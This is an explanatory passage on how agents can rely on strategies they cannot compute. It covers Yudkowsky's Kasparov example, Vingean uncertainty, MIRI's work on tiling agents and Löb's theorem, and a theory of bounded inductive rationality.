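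People can also learn a strategy from someone who has already found it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment where successive generations of players watched demonstrations by earlier ones. In groups with only human players, almost nobody described the best strategy when asked how they had approached the task. The exception was one group that found it in the third generation, and half of its fourth generation described it. In groups that included machine players, between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation described it. They had seen demonstrations but not other players' written explanations, so they had to work out the strategy from the moves.

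### Letting a stronger player choose the moves

A person can often use a strategy without ever learning it, by letting somebody else carry it out. In *Belief in intelligence*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, play a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would predict the same move for both, whichever looks best to him. But he expects Kasparov to win.

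His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. In both cases he knows the other person's goal and believes they are good enough to achieve it.

The spectator's knowledge of Kasparov's next move is *de dicto*:

K ∃m (Kasparov plays m ∧ m keeps the win).

But if a beginner may ask Kasparov to take over, the beginner can choose "let Kasparov play" and may know *de re* that it wins. The passenger likewise knows which car to get into. The new option gives the agent a strategy they know how to use, as it did for the card player who could call out a suit to a dealer who saw the cards.

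Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that one can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A commenter on the essay replies that any thermostat makes this possible. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat adjusts the heating to whatever happens. This seems right, but the evidence differs between the two cases. We know how a thermostat works, while most of Kasparov's admirers have only his record to go on. Predictions based on that record failed in 1997, when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue.

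*Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue to show why such predictions are possible only for agents that aren't logically omniscient. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it found something you missed, but if RandomBlue does, you think it has blundered. Someone who could work out all the consequences of the position would not have the same expectations about both programs' next moves.

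The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much smarter than himself. *Vinge's Principle*, an online encyclopedia entry on Arbital, applies the point to chess. If you could predict Deep Blue's moves without a machine's help, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. The principle doesn't hold in games simple enough for people to solve. For example, anyone who knows the rule for the race game can predict every winning move a perfect player will make.

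The people who built Deep Blue had to approve a player whose moves they couldn't foresee. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they relied on their understanding of how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. The entry's rule for such cases is to talk about the other agent's actions only inside quantifiers. One may rely on "whatever move it makes will be a good one", but not on knowing which move that is. The same applies to an agent's own future thinking. A chess player who decides to think for another minute trusts that the thoughts will help, without knowing what they will be.

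In *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) study an AI system that designs a more intelligent successor. They argue that the system has to reason about its successor abstractly, since a system that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent. They conclude that the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser does not capture this abstract reasoning, and instead review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors.

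According to *Tiling agents*, trust in this setting means being able to prove that whatever conclusions the successor reaches will be true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way:

1. The agent wants to build a successor that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe.
2. To approve this design, the agent tries to prove, for every action b: "if there is a proof that b is safe, then b is safe."
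3. Löb's theorem says that a formal system can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.
4. So if the two use the same system, the agent can prove the statement in step 2 only for actions that it can already prove safe itself.

The agent can therefore trust the successor's proofs only where it doesn't need them. It could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. The existing solutions get around this obstacle in the standard examples, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop, calls them "by no means satisfactory".

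Abram Demski, who has continued this research, now prefers to look for trust based on probabilities instead of proofs. His *Seeking Collaborators* describes the whole subject as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He rejects a solution that lets agents look up the result of any computation, including their own, because trusting someone is easy if you can foresee everything they will do. Logical induction, a theory of beliefs about unfinished computations, has so far led to only limited results about trust.

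How much an agent needs to trust others depends on whether it can check the result. If a stranger offers you the code to a safe and a wrong code does no harm, you can just try it. If a wrong code locks you out, you need reason to believe the stranger knows the code and wants you to get in. A proof of knowledge could establish that they know the code, but not that they will give you the right one. If a chess player or a driver acts for you, you also have to trust them to keep pursuing your goal until the end, because you can't judge each step as they take it.

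### A standard for agents that cannot compute the best option

An agent sometimes has to choose when there is nobody to ask and no time to finish a search. Under most theories of rational choice, it should take the option with the highest expected value, and these theories assume that it can work out which option that is. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops this assumption of logical omniscience.

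They also point out that it leads to contradictions when the outcome depends on a description of the agent. Suppose a perfect predictor puts a prize behind whichever of two doors the agent won't open. An agent that could work out every truth would know where the prize was and open that door, but then the prize would be behind the other one. Games raise the same difficulty, because each player tries to predict the others.

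In their theory, a hypothesis recommends options and promises a specific reward for taking them. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those that promise high rewards and deliver them.

For example, suppose an agent bets every day on whether a distant digit of π is even, and wins $1 if it is right. It can't compute the digits in time. One hypothesis recommends "even" every day and forecasts average winnings of 90 cents a day. The agent tries this now and then, earns about 50 cents on average, and stops relying on it. If a fast program can predict the digits, the hypothesis that uses it can accurately forecast winnings of the full dollar, so the agent will come to follow that hypothesis without needing to know beforehand that such a program exists.

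As in Levin search, the agent tries all the programs within its reach, but it judges them by their record instead of checking each answer. It keeps testing because a good hypothesis may do badly at first by chance. The tests can become rarer over time, so that its average loss from bad hypotheses shrinks.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result about which strategies several such agents can settle on when they play against each other. Demski notes that folk theorems usually allow almost any outcome, including ones that are bad for everyone. Agents that meet the standard may therefore fail to find a joint plan that would suit them all.

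The standard also applies only to a long series of choices where the agent survives its mistakes. It describes how a player might improve over thousands of games of Hex, but it places no requirement on any single move. A person with one chance to enter a safe's code can't test a hypothesis and then try again using what they learned.
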